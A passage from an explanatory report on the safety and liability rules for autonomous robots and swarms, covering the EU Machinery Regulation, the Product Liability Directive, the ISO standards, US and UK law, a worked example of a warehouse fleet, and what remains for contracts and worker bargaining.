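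This arrangement puts a human on the loop. The supervisor does not have to watch constantly or approve any action, and has only a few commands. An officer could therefore have everything the Regulation requires and still be unable to tell the robots to search the east side first.

The rule could also cause problems for a search swarm. If thick walls cut off the radio link, robots that lose contact with their supervisor might have to stop, perhaps in a doorway. The Regulation separately requires that a failed wireless connection not create a hazard, so designers would have to find a safe way for the robots to carry on or withdraw.

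#### Records of safety decisions

The Regulation requires two kinds of record. The first covers interventions in the machine and the versions of its safety software, and must remain available for five years after each upload. The second, required only for self-evolving machines with software-based safety systems, covers data on their safety-related decisions and must be kept for one year.

Both exist only to show a national authority, when it makes a reasoned request, that the machine complies with the Regulation. A worker who wants to know why a robot hit her can't demand them under these rules. The Regulation also doesn't require the other things that make a swarm's logs useful, such as synchronised clocks or a record of what the operator's screen displayed.

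#### Self-evolving behaviour

Several of the strictest rules depend on whether a machine has "self-evolving behaviour", which the Regulation doesn't define. The term clearly covers a robot that keeps learning on the job, but it is less clear whether it covers one whose model stopped changing after training. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that the term covers far more than many technologists would assume.

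Manufacturers of self-evolving machines must assess hazards that could arise as the machines' behaviour changes in foreseeable ways. A machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The movement space is easy to define in a warehouse but harder in a burning building that the robots have never entered.

The Regulation also requires such a machine, where relevant, to communicate to operators "what it is going to do and why". This comes close to what researchers mean by transparency. But "operators" are the people who run, move, clean or repair the machine, so the rule does not require it to explain itself to bystanders or managers. The rule also does not cover a swarm that follows fixed rules, however hard its behaviour is to understand.

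Manufacturers of any machine must reduce operators' fatigue and stress as far as possible. They must take into account principles including avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration" and avoiding a work rate set by the machine. A swarm that needs an officer to watch a screen for three hours is hard to reconcile with this requirement.

### Who pays when a robot injures someone

Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it, both of which matter for robots that work in groups.

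Software counts as a product, whether or not it is sold inside a robot. A manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by its updates, or by a missing safety update, as long as it controls the product's software. An employer who substantially modifies a robot without the manufacturer's consent and then puts it into service can also become liable as a manufacturer.

It would be difficult for a warehouse picker to prove a fault in a robot's software, so the Directive helps her in stages:

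1. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it has. The order must be proportionate and can protect trade secrets.
2. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the robot was defective. It also does so if she shows that the robot broke a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
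3. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided she shows that what it presumes is likely.

The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption. It is also not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. This defence probably wouldn't help the company whose simulations missed the blocked exit, because more simulations would have revealed the problem. The casualty's family could therefore get compensation even though nobody had been careless.

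The Directive also limits a manufacturer's ability to shift blame to whoever was nearest the accident. The manufacturer can't reduce what it owes because someone else, such as the officer on duty, also made a mistake, though it can if the injured person was partly at fault.

Disclosure covers only evidence that the defendant has. If the warehouse holds the logs and the picker sues the manufacturer, the manufacturer may have little to disclose. The picker has three years to start a claim from when she learns of the damage, the defect and who is liable, but the record of safety decisions need only be kept for one year. An injured worker should therefore ask straight away for the data to be preserved.

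Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the Directive, and it does not cover damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. The picker could claim for a broken foot, but the warehouse would have to rely on its contract with the supplier for the broken shelves.

### Standards for arms, trucks and humanoids

Laws like the Machinery Regulation set goals and leave the technical detail to standards. If a manufacturer follows a standard the EU has formally recognised for this purpose, its machine is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Other standards are still useful evidence of good practice.

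ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots, mostly arms. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including the tools and surrounding workspace. The 2025 edition incorporates earlier guidance on people and robots sharing a workspace, including limits on contact force, and adds cybersecurity requirements where cybersecurity affects safety.

ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, including many mobile warehouse robots, and the systems they belong to. It sets requirements for features such as braking, stability and detecting people. It also covers the site, because a robot that is safe in a wide aisle may trap someone in a narrow one. It doesn't cover areas open to people who are unaware of the hazards, so it would be a poor basis for approving a swarm that searches an office full of visitors.

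Humanoids like Atlas need their own safety requirements because they have to balance and may fall on someone nearby if their power is cut, whereas a wheeled robot would stop. ISO began work in 2025 on ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial mobile robots that actively keep their balance. A company that introduces humanoids before the standard is finished will have to justify much of its safety case from first principles.

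None of these standards was written for robot swarms. ISO 3691-4 can help with a centrally controlled fleet, but it doesn't cover how to show that robots following local rules will behave acceptably as a group. The warehouse interviewee in the 2020 study would trust a swarm only after it had passed safety regulations, but there are still no rules specific to swarms.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

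The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no specific standard for robots. It relies on general rules, such as those on guarding machines and cutting off their power during repairs, and on the "general duty clause" of a 1970 law. The clause requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA's technical manual has a chapter on industrial robots, but it is guidance and creates no new duties.

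To enforce the general duty clause, OSHA must show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that it could feasibly be reduced. Published standards can help prove both. A hazard that emerges only when many robots interact may go unrecognised until it has hurt someone, so the clause works better for familiar hazards than for new ones.

In Great Britain, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and others so far as is reasonably practicable. This duty is broader than the American clause because employers must look for risks, not just deal with recognised ones. Regulations from 1998 require work equipment to be suitable and well maintained, and employers must consult safety representatives about the health and safety consequences of new technology. Machines still come under 2008 regulations based on the EU's old Machinery Directive,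 which has no rules on self-evolving behaviour.

### An autonomous fleet in an EU warehouse

Suppose a warehouse in the EU buys a fleet of 80 mobile robots that a company launches in March 2028. A central computer assigns the routes. Each robot has a machine-learning camera system that brakes for people. The same software measures how fast each picker works and gives faster pickers more orders.

For simplicity, one company makes everything, and the braking system counts as self-evolving. The main duties would be as follows:

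| | Maker | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| The fleet as a machine | Assess risks from the robots' interaction, reduce them, supply instructions and affix the CE mark | Assess the risks on its own site, follow the instructions, train staff and maintain the robots |
| Camera braking | Have an outside body assess it and enable one-year records of safety decisions | Keep it working and take unsafe robots out of use |
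| Supervision | Provide alerts and the means to stop, restart or make the robots safe | Give a trained person time to use them |
| Software that allocates work | Build in logs, clear information and human oversight | Appoint competent overseers, keep logs for at least six months and inform workers beforehand |
| Introduction of the fleet | | Consult workers or their representatives on its health and safety consequences |
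| An injury | Compensate people for damage from defects and disclose evidence in court | Meet its duties under national law on workplace accidents |

The duty to consult comes from a 1989 directive on health and safety at work, which covers the planning and introduction of new technologies. The duty applies to any robot, high-risk or not.

The AI Act gives workers a right to information about the AI that allocates orders, which mostly affects how hard people work, but not about the AI in the brakes, which could kill someone. Even that right might never have applied if the company had launched identical software in November 2027.

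If the employer later added 40 robots from another supplier, it should find out who is responsible for the combined fleet before switching the robots on. Otherwise, the employer could take on the manufacturer's duties without realising.

### What the law leaves to contracts and bargaining

EU law meets some of the conditions that professionals attach to their trust, but usually only in part:

| What users asked for | What the law provides | What they must arrange themselves |
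|---|---|---|
| To see what the robots are doing | Alerts to a supervisor, and explanations from self-evolving machines | Clear summaries, doubtful rooms, the age of the data |
| Records for investigations | Limited records, mainly for authorities | Access, synchronised clocks, longer storage |
| Robots that are easy to keep ready | Safe maintenance and instructions | Repair times, spares, guaranteed availability |
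| A person who decides | The power to stop, and oversight of high-risk AI | Which actions need approval, how many robots per supervisor |
| A say in whether robots come | Information and consultation | A veto, job guarantees |

A buyer can settle most of the issues in the first three rows by contract. A fire service could require the supplier to hand over every robot's log within a day of an incident, in a format that an outside investigator can read, and to keep 50 robots ready 99% of the time. Small buyers have less bargaining power, so volunteer fire departments might do better to buy jointly.

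Contracts between a supplier and an employer rarely protect the staff, who aren't parties to them. Data protection law limits how an employer can use recordings of its workers, but a union or works council may want a firmer rule, such as a ban on using the robots' logs to rank or discipline staff.

Workers' influence depends on national law. In Germany, an employer generally needs the works council's agreement, or an arbitration ruling, before it introduces equipment that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance. This would cover many robots with cameras and give the council real influence over what they record. The council has no veto over automation as such, though it can negotiate over the change and over compensation if robots are going to eliminate many jobs. A union that wants a veto over the robots themselves, as Hyundai's workers demanded, would generally have to win it in bargaining.
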